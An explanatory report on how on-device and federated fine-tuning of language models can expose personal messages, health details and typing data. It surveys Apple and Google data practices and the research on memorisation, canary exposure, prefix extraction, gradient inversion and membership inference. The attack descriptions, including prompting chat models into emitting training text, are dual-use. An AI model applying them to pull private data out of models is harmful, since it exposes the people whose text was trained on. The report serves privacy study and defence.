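# Privacy risks of on-device language models: what sensitive text, medical records and behavioural logs expose during fine-tuning

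## How a model on a phone comes to be trained on personal data

An on-device language model runs on the user's own phone, tablet or computer instead of on a company's servers. Both major phone systems, iOS and Android, ship with one. According to Apple's announcement, its third generation of models includes one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are adjusted during training) and a larger one with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. On-device models are attractive for privacy because text need not leave the phone. For example, the model that prioritises notifications runs entirely on the device, though Apple may send other requests to its own servers if they need more computing power.

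Running a model does not train it. When a phone gives the model a message or a health note, the model produces an answer, but its weights do not change. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) reports that the large models shipped with phones do not learn from the messages and emails stored there, and that every user gets identical weights. Any personalisation comes from retrieval, in which software selects a few relevant records and adds them to the prompt for that one request. Running a model locally can still expose data in the ways any software can, for example if an app keeps a log of prompts, but on its own it creates none of the leaks that come from training.

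### What training changes

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training runs through example texts and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

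where $\Phi$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the text that should follow it and $y_{<t}$ for the part of that text before position $t$. Nobody has to label anything, since the next word in a person's own message is already the right answer. The formula also makes no distinction between general patterns and private facts. If the training text contains "my appointment with Dr Osei", the sum grows when the model gives "Osei" a higher probability after "Dr", just as it grows when the model gets better at grammar.

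Fine-tuning is more of the same training, started from a finished model (the base model) and run on a smaller, more specific set of texts. In its full form it changes every weight, which is too much for a phone: training needs three extra values in memory for every weight it adjusts. Most fine-tuning on phones therefore uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the base model stays frozen. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model consists largely of matrices, and LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ with

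$$W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$, called the rank, is small. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model, and every later difference comes from the fine-tuning data.

A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4,194,304 weights. An adapter of rank 8 for that matrix has $8 \times (2{,}048 + 2{,}048) = 32{,}768$, less than one percent as many. Hu and colleagues used low-rank adapters to cut the file saved for a fine-tuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

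Everything the model learned from the personal data is in the small matrices $A$ and $B$. The base model is the same on every phone, so anyone who has it and copies the adapter file has the whole personalised model. Merging the adapter into the base weights hides little, because anyone with the original $W$ can subtract it from the merged weights to recover $BA$, up to rounding.

### Three routes into training

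In the first route, both the data and the training stay on the phone. Geyko and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training on one user's history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and about half a battery charge. They also trained movie-tagging adapters on the phone for 100 users, at a median of three minutes each, and accuracy rose from 0.366 to 0.486. In a control run on a server, an adapter trained on the user's own history added 12.7 points of accuracy, while one trained on somebody else's history added 1.2. So the adapter encoded something specific to the person, which is both the purpose of personalisation and the source of the risk. The gain was about one point or less on sorting news and writing headlines, and all of these tests used a public benchmark, not the contents of anyone's phone.

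Other groups have built similar systems for Android. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026), Zheng, Cheng and colleagues train an adapter as a nightly background job on the phone's AI chip. In *MobileFineTuner* (2025), Geng, Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a health assistant on records of sleep, heart rate, walking distance and screen time. These are research systems, and even in research, a method labelled "on-device" may not run entirely on a phone. Of 13 earlier methods that Geng and colleagues surveyed, seven existed only as simulations, four ran on developer boards or similar hardware, and two ran on phones. One of those two sent the user's data to a server to prepare the training.

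An adapter on a phone can also come from an app developer. Apple (2025) lets developers fine-tune its on-device model by training adapters on data they supply.

The second route is federated learning, which phones have used for years. Many devices each train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server. Google's keyboard, Gboard, trains models this way for next-word prediction and suggested completions, and Apple adopted the method for its own keyboard in iOS 13. Every user again gets the same finished keyboard model, but it has learned from what users typed.

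The third route is upload with the user's agreement. When iOS 27 came out in September 2026, the setup screen for Apple's new assistant offered two choices, "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that agreeing lets Apple collect a user's text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate. Apple had asked for much the same data before, but according to press passages collected in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026), it now also uses the data to train its general language models. Apple had earlier said that it used no private personal data or user interactions for that purpose. The setting does not cover everything on the phone, but the shared data can include messages that users dictate.

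Consent is often looser for chatbots that people use through an app. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) found in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that by September 2025 all the major providers they examined trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out. At OpenAI, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could release the whole conversation for training even if the user had opted out.

### One round of federated averaging

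*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, the standard method for the federated route. The method runs in rounds, and at the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, with weights $w_t$.

1. The server picks some of the available participants, which the literature calls clients. Phones usually volunteer only when they are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
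2. Each chosen client downloads $w_t$.
3. Client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples, perhaps going over them several times, and ends up with slightly different weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The client sends these weights back, or the difference from $w_t$, which amounts to the same thing. This is its update.
5. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^k$$

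The sum runs over the clients in the round, and $n$ is their total number of examples. If three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their results count for 10, 30 and 60 percent, so the person who types the most has the most influence on the new model. When the clients fine-tune with LoRA, $w$ can stand for the adapter alone, which makes the updates small.

The raw text stays on the phone throughout, but the update can reveal some of it. How much depends on step 3. In the simplest version, the client takes a single training step on all its data, so that $w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \eta g_k$. The gradient $g_k$ determines the direction in which that client's data moves the weights, and $\eta$ is the step size. The server knows $w_t$ and $\eta$, so it can calculate $g_k$ exactly from the update. With more local steps, the update combines many gradients, each computed at slightly different weights,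 which makes it harder for an attacker to recover the text.

McMahan and colleagues recognised the problem from the start, noting in a footnote that for a simple model with one input per vocabulary word, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. An update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and usually contains much less. However, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the basic method has no formal privacy guarantee.

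### Many phones or a few institutions

Hospitals, banks and courts that cannot pool their records can run the same algorithm among themselves. Researchers call this cross-silo federated learning, and they call the version with phones cross-device. Avent and colleagues give typical figures for both.

| | Phones (cross-device) | Institutions (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
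| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | possibly all of them |
| How often one client takes part | probably once per training task | possibly every round |
| Can the server address a particular client? | no | yes |

The difference matters a great deal for privacy. In a round of 1,000 phones with equal amounts of data, each phone contributes a thousandth of the average and probably never takes part again, whereas each of four hospitals contributes a quarter of the average in every round and is identified by name.

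It also changes what the participants can find out about each other. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) explains that the difference between two successive global models equals the sum of the clients' updates, each weighted by its client's share of the data. A client knows its own contribution to that sum and can subtract it. In a federation of two hospitals, this leaves the other hospital's weighted update, while in one of 1,000 phones it leaves only the combined updates of the other 999.

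Most studies of attacks on federated language models use a small number of clients, often simulated on one machine. Their results apply fairly directly to hospitals, but much less to a keyboard with millions of users.

### Who can look, and at what

The server operator is in the strongest position to extract personal data, because without extra protection they can inspect every update from every client in every round. Researchers distinguish honest-but-curious operators, who follow the procedure and only study the updates they receive, from malicious ones. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) lists ways a malicious operator can make the updates reveal more, including altering the model's design or the weights sent to clients.

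Another client receives the global model in each round it takes part in, but not other clients' individual updates. It can compare successive versions of the model, and a malicious client can also send back manipulated updates. Engineers at the company may have access to intermediate versions, sometimes from several training runs.

Everyone who receives the finished model also has some access to it. This is by far the largest group, because a public keyboard model can reach hundreds of millions of devices. An app that can only send the model prompts and collect its answers has black-box access. Someone who has taken full control of a phone has white-box access, which means they can read the weights themselves.

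*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google limits access to the training updates from its keyboard. The server averages the updates immediately, without logging individual ones or giving anyone access to them. Approved engineers can access the averaged model after each round, and many more parties can access the final model. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, can hide individual updates even from the server by showing it only their sum.

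The other two routes have fewer kinds of observer. If training never leaves the phone, no server or other client is involved, and the risk comes from apps that can query the personalised model and from people who get hold of the phone or the adapter file. If the phone uploads the data, the company has the original text. According to press coverage quoted by Tsai, Apple's policy allows "review personnel" to examine collected data, but it is unclear whether they work for Apple or for a contractor.

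### The kinds of leak

Researchers use five terms for what an observer might achieve:

- *Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, so this can sound harmless. But if a hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, a yes reveals a diagnosis.
- *User inference* means deciding whether a given person's data was used at all. The attacker does not need the training records, only some other text by the same person, such as a few public posts.
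- *Extraction* means getting the model to output text from its training data, for instance by giving it the beginning of a message and letting it continue. A phone number that comes out counts only if the model got it from the training data and did not simply guess it, and researchers have special tests for telling the two apart.
- *Gradient inversion* means reconstructing the training text from an update. It needs no finished model, but it does need access to the update, which usually means the server.
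- *Inference of unstated traits* means working out something the text never says, such as the writer's age or home town, from hints in it.

A language model can infer a personal trait without being trained on data from anyone's phone. For example, a base model can guess a writer's age from a few messages in its prompt. If a model is trained on those messages, someone who never had them could also learn the trait from the resulting update or adapter.

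Research has covered these dangers very unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92 percent dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of conversations. The inference of traits, leaks through AI agents and the piecing together of public information about a person accounted for the remaining 8 percent.

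## Which personal data on-device models read and which of it enters training

An assistant on a phone may read an email once to answer a question and keep nothing. The phone may also store the text in an index, a local database that makes later searches fast. Only training changes the model's weights. The phone can compute an update from the email for federated learning, or it can send the text to the maker, who trains on it directly. An index is sensitive because it holds the exact text, but a user can delete an entry from it, while removing one email from the weights of a trained model is much harder.

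Privacy documents often use a vaguer word than "train", such as "improve". A company that uses data to "improve" a product may be training a model or only counting errors.

### Typed text in Gboard

People use the Gboard keyboard in nearly every app, so it handles messages, searches and notes. In *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, Sun and Sun (2024) list the features that rely on Gboard's language models: next-word prediction, autocorrection, suggested completions, swipe typing and proofreading. They also acknowledge that typed text can contain usernames and credit card numbers.

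The model only has to read what the user is typing to suggest a word or correct a typo. Google also trains Gboard's models on typed text through federated learning, with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one user can change the result. Sun and Sun do not break this down by feature, so it is unclear, for example, whether Google treats a paragraph submitted for proofreading differently from ordinary typing. Their account is from April 2024, and practice may have changed since.

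Google also uses text typed in Gboard to learn which new words people are using, because Gboard's models work with a fixed list of words. One of its methods builds up common words a character at a time. Once many phones have reported "CO", the phone of someone who typed "COVID-19" reports "COV", not the whole word. The method discards rare beginnings, so a surname that only a few people type should drop out early.

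Google asks a different group of 500,000 users for each character position. It looks for words of up to 15 characters, so a complete run can involve 7.5 million people. Sun and Sun report that repeated runs found words accounting for 16.8 percent of the English typing that fell outside the list, and 17.5 percent of the Indonesian. This process counts words and doesn't train the model, though the words it finds can end up in the model's vocabulary.

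Few languages have enough Gboard users for this. For languages with fewer users, Google was starting to test a system in which phones upload encrypted data that only a protected process on the server can decrypt. Unlike in ordinary federated learning, the data leaves the phone.

### What Siri AI reads and stores on the phone

Siri AI is the new assistant in iOS 27. According to Apple's June press release (2026), it can find a restaurant a friend recommended in a message or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can also answer questions about what is on the screen. It finds personal information through Spotlight, the iPhone's search system. Spotlight's index covers messages, emails, photos and any third-party apps whose developers connect them. Apple says the index works entirely on the device.

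*How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026), a guide for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes this deeper access as the trade-off for a more useful assistant. It also notes that iOS 27 merges Siri with Spotlight, so someone who pulls down on the screen to look for an app or a contact now also opens Siri.

Requests that need a larger model go to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple says these servers do not store the data or let the company see it, but it may still record details such as the size of a request and how long it took.

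Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (version of 26 October 2026) also describes a history, kept on the device, of what the user has said to Siri and Dictation. Siri may use this history to personalise its behaviour. Conversations in the new Siri app sync between a user's devices and are encrypted so that Apple cannot read them. Siri Suggestions uses browsing history, emails, messages, images, notifications, contacts and information from other apps to learn how a person uses the phone. For instance, it can suggest whom to send a photo to based on who is in it. Apple states that it does not store these suggestions on its servers.

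A feature can adapt to a person without training a model on their data. Siri AI can imitate how a user writes to each recipient, for example by drafting an email to a manager as short bullet points if the user usually writes to them that way. Fine-tuning could achieve this, but adding a few earlier emails to the prompt could work just as well. Geyko and colleagues report that shipped language models are personalised through this kind of retrieval. Apple does not explain in its press release which method Siri uses.

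Speech recognition is the most likely case of training on the phone itself. Apple refers to "personalized speech recognition models" that run on the device and may use information stored there, but does not explain how the phone personalises them. Even if the phone does train these models, they turn sound into text and are separate from the language model that writes Siri's answers.

### What Apple receives without the opt-in

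A user who chooses "Not Now" on the setup screen still sends Apple some data. How Apple uses it depends on the kind.

Search requests are the most revealing, because Apple keeps the words. If someone asks Siri to play an album or look something up on the web, Apple stores the query and uses it to improve Search, Siri and related features. Users can turn off the Help Apple Improve Search setting, but if they have also agreed to help improve Siri, they have to turn off both to stop Apple from storing their Siri searches.

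Apple also stores data about each request to Siri, Dictation or Translate, such as the category of the request, whether it succeeded, technical details of the device and, if location is switched on for Siri, the device's approximate location. Apple may keep this data for up to two years and use it to fine-tune Siri, Search, Voice Control, Translate and its speech recognition models, so some data from people who never opted in can enter training. Apple's examples do not include the wording of requests, but the list may not be complete.

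The phone may also send context to help Siri understand names. This includes contacts' names and relationships (such as "my dad"), the names a user has given to people in Photos, the titles of reminder lists, and the names of installed apps. This data can be quite personal, since one of the apps might belong to a fertility clinic. Apple says it uses the data only to check whether Siri understood a request and to help the user's devices understand speech better. This wording implies that the data, though uploaded, does not train a general model.

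Apple does not store audio unless the user opts in.

### Apple's opt-in and its earlier promise

When Apple introduced its first foundation models (the general models behind its AI features) in 2024, it wrote that "we never use our users' private personal data or user interactions" to train them. Apple repeated the commitment in nearly the same words in a summary of training data published on 1 January (Apple, 2026) and in its June announcement of the third generation.

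Apple then added an exception for users who explicitly choose to help improve the models. MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*, a September 2026 article on a German news site, compared versions of the June announcement and found that the promise was unconditional until the end of August. Users make the choice on a setup screen in iOS 27. As Miller quotes it, the request begins "Help improve foundation models and Siri", so users who read it learn what the data is for. MacTechNews is more critical of the design, which has a prominent blue button for agreeing and a grey one for declining. "Not Now" also suggests that the request will appear again.

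Under the October version of Apple's Siri privacy document, users who agree to the older "Improve Siri and Dictation" setting or the new "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence" setting allow Apple to "collect, store, and review additional data". This includes audio and text from Siri, Dictation and Translate and, for people who use the Siri app, "your conversation history with Siri".

Miller wrote in September that the type of data Apple collects had not changed. That is true of the broad categories of text and audio, but the Siri app is new, and long conversations with a chatbot are likely to reveal more about a user than requests to set a timer.

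For details, the October document refers readers to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, which has the same date. This second document names only the older setting and states that "transcripts may be used to fine-tune Siri", along with Search, Voice Control, Translate and speech recognition. Neither document mentions foundation models, so the setup screen is clearer about the new purpose than they are.

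The second document partly explains who reviews the data, which the press coverage that Tsai collected left open. Only Apple employees may listen to audio. For transcripts, Apple mentions "graders" without stating who employs them. Reviewers may also see relevant context, such as the names of contacts or installed apps. Apple may keep the shared data for up to two years, or longer for the small part that people have reviewed.

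Apple labels the data with a random code that changes several times an hour and is not tied to the user's account. This makes it hard to gather one person's requests into a profile, but it does not change the text. A dictated message such as "tell Ama the biopsy is on Thursday" still contains a name and a medical fact, and both enter training if the transcript is used. According to MacTechNews, Apple also promises on the setup screen to take steps to remove personal details. Neither privacy document describes those steps, so outsiders cannot judge how many names and numbers remain.

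Shared data can also include text that the user never said or typed. Under the older setting, Apple may store "the response Siri provides" together with the request, and a history of conversations in the Siri app would naturally contain both sides. If a user asks for a confirmation number and Siri reads it out from an email, that part of the email enters the conversation, even though the index stays on the phone as promised. If the user has opted in, it can then reach Apple and perhaps a training set. The same could happen to a friend's message that Siri quotes or summarises, although the friend has not agreed to share it. This follows from Apple's wording, but there is no public evidence of how often it happens or what Apple's filtering catches.

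The preference a user sets on an iPhone also applies to any new connected Apple device they set up with that phone, until they change it on the new device. It can therefore cover a watch, or a HomePod speaker that other people in the household talk to.

Users who share Device Analytics let Apple collect aggregate trends about the content its AI features process, using techniques meant to prevent it from seeing any individual's content. Users can also connect Siri to ChatGPT. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, if they sign in to their ChatGPT account, OpenAI may log their requests and attachments and train on them, depending on the account's settings.

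### Android's personal assistants

Google is building something for Android that is similar to Apple's index. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) reports that assistants may rely on a knowledge graph that connects emails, messages, calendar events and a person's interactions across apps. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. It might link a flight in an email to a calendar entry, and both to the sister who wrote that she would be at the airport.

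Those links can make a graph more sensitive than the separate records, since they save an intruder much of the work of piecing the records together. Google addresses this risk by keeping the data in an isolated part of the phone that is designed to let only the finished answer out.

Ang and Jiang list three kinds of software meant to run there: databases that store and index personal information, models that answer requests, and agents that combine the two. Running the models there depends on a planned connection to AICore, the Android component that provides them. The list doesn't include fine-tuning, so the graph counts as indexed data that a model reads, and it is unclear whether Google intends to train anything on it. Phone makers can also replace Google's database with their own, so the answer may differ between brands.

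### Health data, wearables and other makers

Neither of Apple's two Siri privacy documents mentions records from its Health app, but ordinary text can still contain health information. A message to a doctor is indexed like any other message. Someone who uses Translate during a hospital visit may say things that would appear in a medical record. If they have opted in, Apple may store that audio and text for up to two years and use the transcripts for fine-tuning.

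A watch has less computing power than a phone, and Apple warns that using Siri on a watch or a HomePod may require it to process more audio and transcripts on its servers. Apple also has a separate opt-in for Voice Control, which lets people operate a device by speech, and for Vocal Shortcuts. If users agree, Apple can store and review their audio and transcripts to improve accessibility features, according to *Improve Assistive Voice Features & Privacy*. Many people rely on these features because of a disability, so the presence of someone's recordings in this collection can itself hint at a health condition.

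Microsoft and Samsung both have features that keep personal data on the user's device. Microsoft released Recall for some Windows computers in April 2025. If the user switches it on, it takes regular snapshots of the screen and makes them searchable. Microsoft said at launch that the snapshots stay on the computer. Samsung introduced its Personal Data Engine with the Galaxy S25 in early 2025. It analyses data on the phone for features such as a daily summary, which can include a health score based on readings from a Samsung watch. Both features store and read personal data, and neither needs to train a model on it.

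### The inventory

The table is based on the makers' own documents, which date from October 2026 for Android and most Apple entries, and from 2024 for Gboard.

| Data | Product | Use | Does it enter training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Gboard | Read for suggestions and corrections; federated learning | Yes, through updates. Split by feature not disclosed |
| New words | Gboard | Counted across many phones | Only as additions to the vocabulary |
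| Messages, emails, photos | Siri AI | Indexed on the phone and read to answer requests | Not directly. Parts that Siri repeats in an answer could enter if the user has opted in |
| Browsing history, notifications, app use | Siri Suggestions | Processed on the phone | Method of learning not disclosed |
| Speech and text given to Siri, Dictation and Translate | Apple | Uploaded and stored with consent | Yes, with consent |
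| Conversation history in the Siri app | Siri AI | Synced in encrypted form; shared with Apple only with consent | With consent, by the setup screen's wording. Filtering not disclosed |
| Search queries | Siri and Search | Stored by default; the user can turn this off | Used to "improve" Siri and Search. Role in training not specified |
| Category, success and approximate location of requests | Siri, Dictation, Translate | Stored by default for up to two years | Yes, possibly, without an opt-in |
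| Contact names, photo labels, installed apps | Siri and Dictation | Sent as context | Not among the uses Apple permits itself |
| Requests passed to ChatGPT | Siri with a signed-in ChatGPT account | Sent to OpenAI | Possibly, depending on account settings |
| Voice Control audio and transcripts | Apple | Uploaded and stored with consent | Used to "improve" accessibility features |
| Emails, messages, calendar, activity across apps | Android assistants | Linked in a knowledge graph on the phone | Not among the uses Google lists |

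## How fine-tuning stores training text and how leakage is measured

The trace that a message leaves in a model's weights depends heavily on how predictable the message was before training.

### Why rare strings leave a trace

Researchers usually describe training as lowering a loss. For a string $s$ that follows a context $c$, the loss in bits is

$$L_\Phi(s \mid c) = -\sum_{t} \log_2 P_\Phi(s_t \mid c, s_{<t})$$

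where $\Phi$ again stands for the weights. Lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the string.

Suppose someone texts a four-digit PIN to their partner, and each digit is one token. A model that has never seen the PIN gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, so the loss over all four digits is 13.3 bits. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.6 bits, and the model will complete "the PIN is" correctly about two times in three.

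Fine-tuning makes most text more probable by teaching the model patterns that many examples share. A model that has learned how people arrange to meet needs little adjustment to predict another message about meeting at seven. A random PIN follows no pattern, so its loss can only fall if the weights change to tie its four digits to their context. That change does not help predict other text, but training makes it anyway because the loss on the PIN counts as much as the loss on anything else.

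In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) call this unintended memorisation, because it doesn't help with the task. In one experiment they added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the remaining digits. The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole dataset. A number the researchers had planted was still the most probable of all the candidates even after they rounded the weights until the model took up about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 1.7 megabytes for the compressed news text.

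### Planted strings and the exposure score

A low loss does not prove memorisation. Any decent English model gives "Mary had a little lamb" a lower loss than four random words, even if it trained on the random words and never on the rhyme. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare a string only with others of the same form. They choose a format with a gap, such as "the PIN is ____", fill the gap at random, and plant the result in the training data. Such planted strings are known as canaries. After training, they compute the loss for every value that could have filled the gap and sort the values from lowest loss to highest. The planted value's place in the list is its rank, and its exposure is

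$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of candidates.

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 candidates. If the planted PIN ranks first, its exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13.3 bits. At rank 100 it is about 6.6 bits. At rank 5,000 it is 1 bit, which is typical for a model that has learned nothing about the PIN. An attacker who works down the list needs half as many guesses for each extra bit of exposure.

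The highest possible score depends on the number of candidates, so scores for different kinds of secret are not comparable. A PIN with an exposure of 13.3 ranks first among its candidates, but a nine-digit number with the same score ranks only about 100,000th.

A string at rank 1 will not necessarily appear in the model's output. One planted nine-digit number began with a 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who accepted its suggestions would have missed the number. An attacker can instead use a search like the one Carlini and colleagues wrote, which extends the most probable partial strings first. It found a planted number in about 100,000 queries, while trying every possible number would have taken a billion. Across many models, this search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

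Stopping training early does not prevent this kind of memorisation. In one run, exposure reached 3 bits after a single pass through the data and 8 bits after three. In another, it peaked at the tenth pass, when the model also did best on text it had not seen.

Leakage depends heavily on how much other data the model trained on. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the sent mail of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public during an investigation. They extracted three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers in those emails. This is the early experiment closest to a personal model on a phone, although the models were small, of an older design, and trained from scratch. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's sentence completion for email, which had trained on the mail of millions of people. A string planted 10,000 times among a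 billion sequences reached an exposure of only about 10, and very rare strings left no measurable trace.

Researchers can also use planted strings to test whether unpredictability causes a model to store text. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model to classify bank customers' questions. They planted 64 records in which the model's answer also had to include a customer's four-digit code. In one version, the question showed the code, and in another it said "[redacted]" instead. The researchers then hid the code and measured exposure. With visible codes, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after each record had appeared 64 times, because the model had learned to copy the code from the question. With redacted codes, it reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances. When the question contained a scrambled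 code that the model could in principle decode, exposure generally fell in between.

An assistant trained to polish emails can copy a phone number from the draft, so memorizing the number would help it little. Training a keyboard model on raw typed text is closer to the redacted case, because the model has to predict every word and has nothing to copy from when a code first appears in a message. Schwarzschild and colleagues still warn against treating low exposure in the visible case as a guarantee of privacy.

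### The true-prefix test

Exposure works best for secrets with a fixed format. For names, addresses and other text that was in the data all along, researchers more often give the model the words that came just before the secret and check how it continues. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, count an identifier $s$ as extractable from its true prefix $c$ if

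$$s = \underset{s' : |s'| = |s|}{\arg\max} \; P_\Phi(s' \mid c)$$

The identifier must be the most probable of all strings of its length. Checking every string is infeasible, so in practice testers have the model generate text greedily, taking the most probable token at each step. Szep and colleagues supply the 50 tokens before a name and generate up to 25 more. In a stronger version of the test, they also supply the name's first letter. The test applies to an attacker who already has part of the record, such as a copy with the names blacked out.

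A single greedy answer understates what a persistent attacker could get. If the model produces the identifier with probability $q$ on each random attempt, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 2 percent, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 87 percent of the time, although the attacker must then pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, cites work in which random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with greedy generation.

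According to the survey, prefix attacks on large models date to 2021, when Carlini and others prompted GPT-2 with partial strings and recovered hundreds of passages from its training data. In a 2022 follow-up, Carlini's group showed that longer prompts extract more memorised text and that memorisation rises roughly with the logarithm of model size. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested chat models, which normally answer a prompt instead of continuing it. They found prompts that made a model stop responding conversationally and produce up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as it did for ordinary queries. All three studies measured memorisation of text from the models' original training, so they are weak evidence of how much a model retains from later fine-tuning on one person's messages.

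### Membership inference

The simplest way for an attacker to tell whether a model trained on a given record is to compute the model's loss on it and answer yes if the loss is low. This mostly picks out easy text, so a better method subtracts the loss from that of a reference model that has not trained on the record:

$$A(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L_\Phi(x)$$

The attacker answers yes if $A(x)$ is above some threshold. The base model is the natural reference for a fine-tuned model, and the attacker can easily obtain a phone's base model because every phone has the same one.

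Suppose "See you tomorrow" has a loss of 9 bits under the base model and 8 under the fine-tuned one, while "Priya's scan is at the Elm Road clinic" has losses of 60 and 40. The first message looks more like training data if we consider only the fine-tuned model's loss, because its loss is lower. Subtracting the fine-tuned loss from the base loss gives scores of 1 and 20, which makes the second message look more like training data.

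The threshold is hard to set because fine-tuning lowers the loss on all text that resembles the training data. A new email by the same person will also score above zero, though usually lower than an email the model trained on. This effect causes false alarms in membership inference, but user inference relies on it.

Other scores need no reference model. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, a rough measure of its complexity. Another compares the loss with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text. A third uses only the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, on the theory that even these should be fairly probable in memorised text.

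Researchers often judge a method by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen outside one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses and got values of 0.5 to 0.6, little or no better than guessing. But they tested only the original training of their models, where each passage is a tiny part of a huge corpus. Fine-tuning may repeat a few hundred personal records several times, so these results are weak evidence about personalised models.

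### Size, repetition, prompt length and task

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in a single pass over a million short texts. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens of it, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The share of memorised texts grew as a power of model size. A model ten times as large memorised about 2.5 times as much from chatbot conversations, 2.7 times as much from computer code and 6.8 times as much from web pages.

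Shrinking a model to fit on a phone therefore reduces memorisation, but by much less than it reduces the model's size. On chatbot conversations, a model a tenth the size would still memorise about 40 percent as much, a reduction by a factor of about 2.5. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five model sizes, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.3.

The kind of text matters even more. The share of texts that a 1.4-billion-parameter model memorised ranged from 0.015 percent for web pages to 4.6 percent for the Enron emails, with chatbot conversations at 4.1 percent. Borkar and colleagues attribute the high rates for email and chat largely to duplicates and templates.

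They also found that memorised texts tend to be ones the base model already finds fairly predictable. This is compatible with the argument about rare strings because exact-match and exposure tests detect different things. A 50-token exact match is easiest to achieve with boilerplate, such as a legal disclaimer under an email. A PIN in the middle of an ordinary sentence can reach the maximum exposure without producing such a match, because the model words the rest of the sentence differently. The model has to store rare text separately to reproduce it, so memorising it often takes more training. Disclosing rare text is also likely to do the most harm.

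Repetition strongly increases the exposure of planted strings. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a median exposure of 4 bits for codes that appeared eight times, while codes that appeared 16 times reached the maximum. Exposure also depends on when the codes appear and on the training schedule. In the 20-billion-parameter model, codes that appeared eight times scored 3.7 bits if they came early in training and 13.3 if they came late. When the training steps shrank over time, the early codes scored higher than the late ones, which scored only 1.3.

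The planted strings also affected one another. Codes that appeared four times scored 3.4 bits when every planted code appeared four times, but they reached the maximum score when the data also included codes with other, mostly higher, repeat counts. The researchers do not establish why. An auditor who plants test strings may therefore change how much the model memorises, and a low score for one set of strings may not hold for another.

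Repetition seems to matter less for names in real documents. Szep and colleagues found that in hospital letters, repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often a model reproduced a name. Models reproduced frequent names in page headers, which were irrelevant to the task, only when training used steps about ten times as large.

In the same study, lengthening the prefix from 25 to 50 tokens helped a great deal, but lengthening it further helped little. However, on a set of synthetic financial documents, the base model also did better with longer prefixes, up to 100 tokens, even though it had not trained on those documents. A longer prefix contains more clues, so success with one is not by itself evidence of memorisation.

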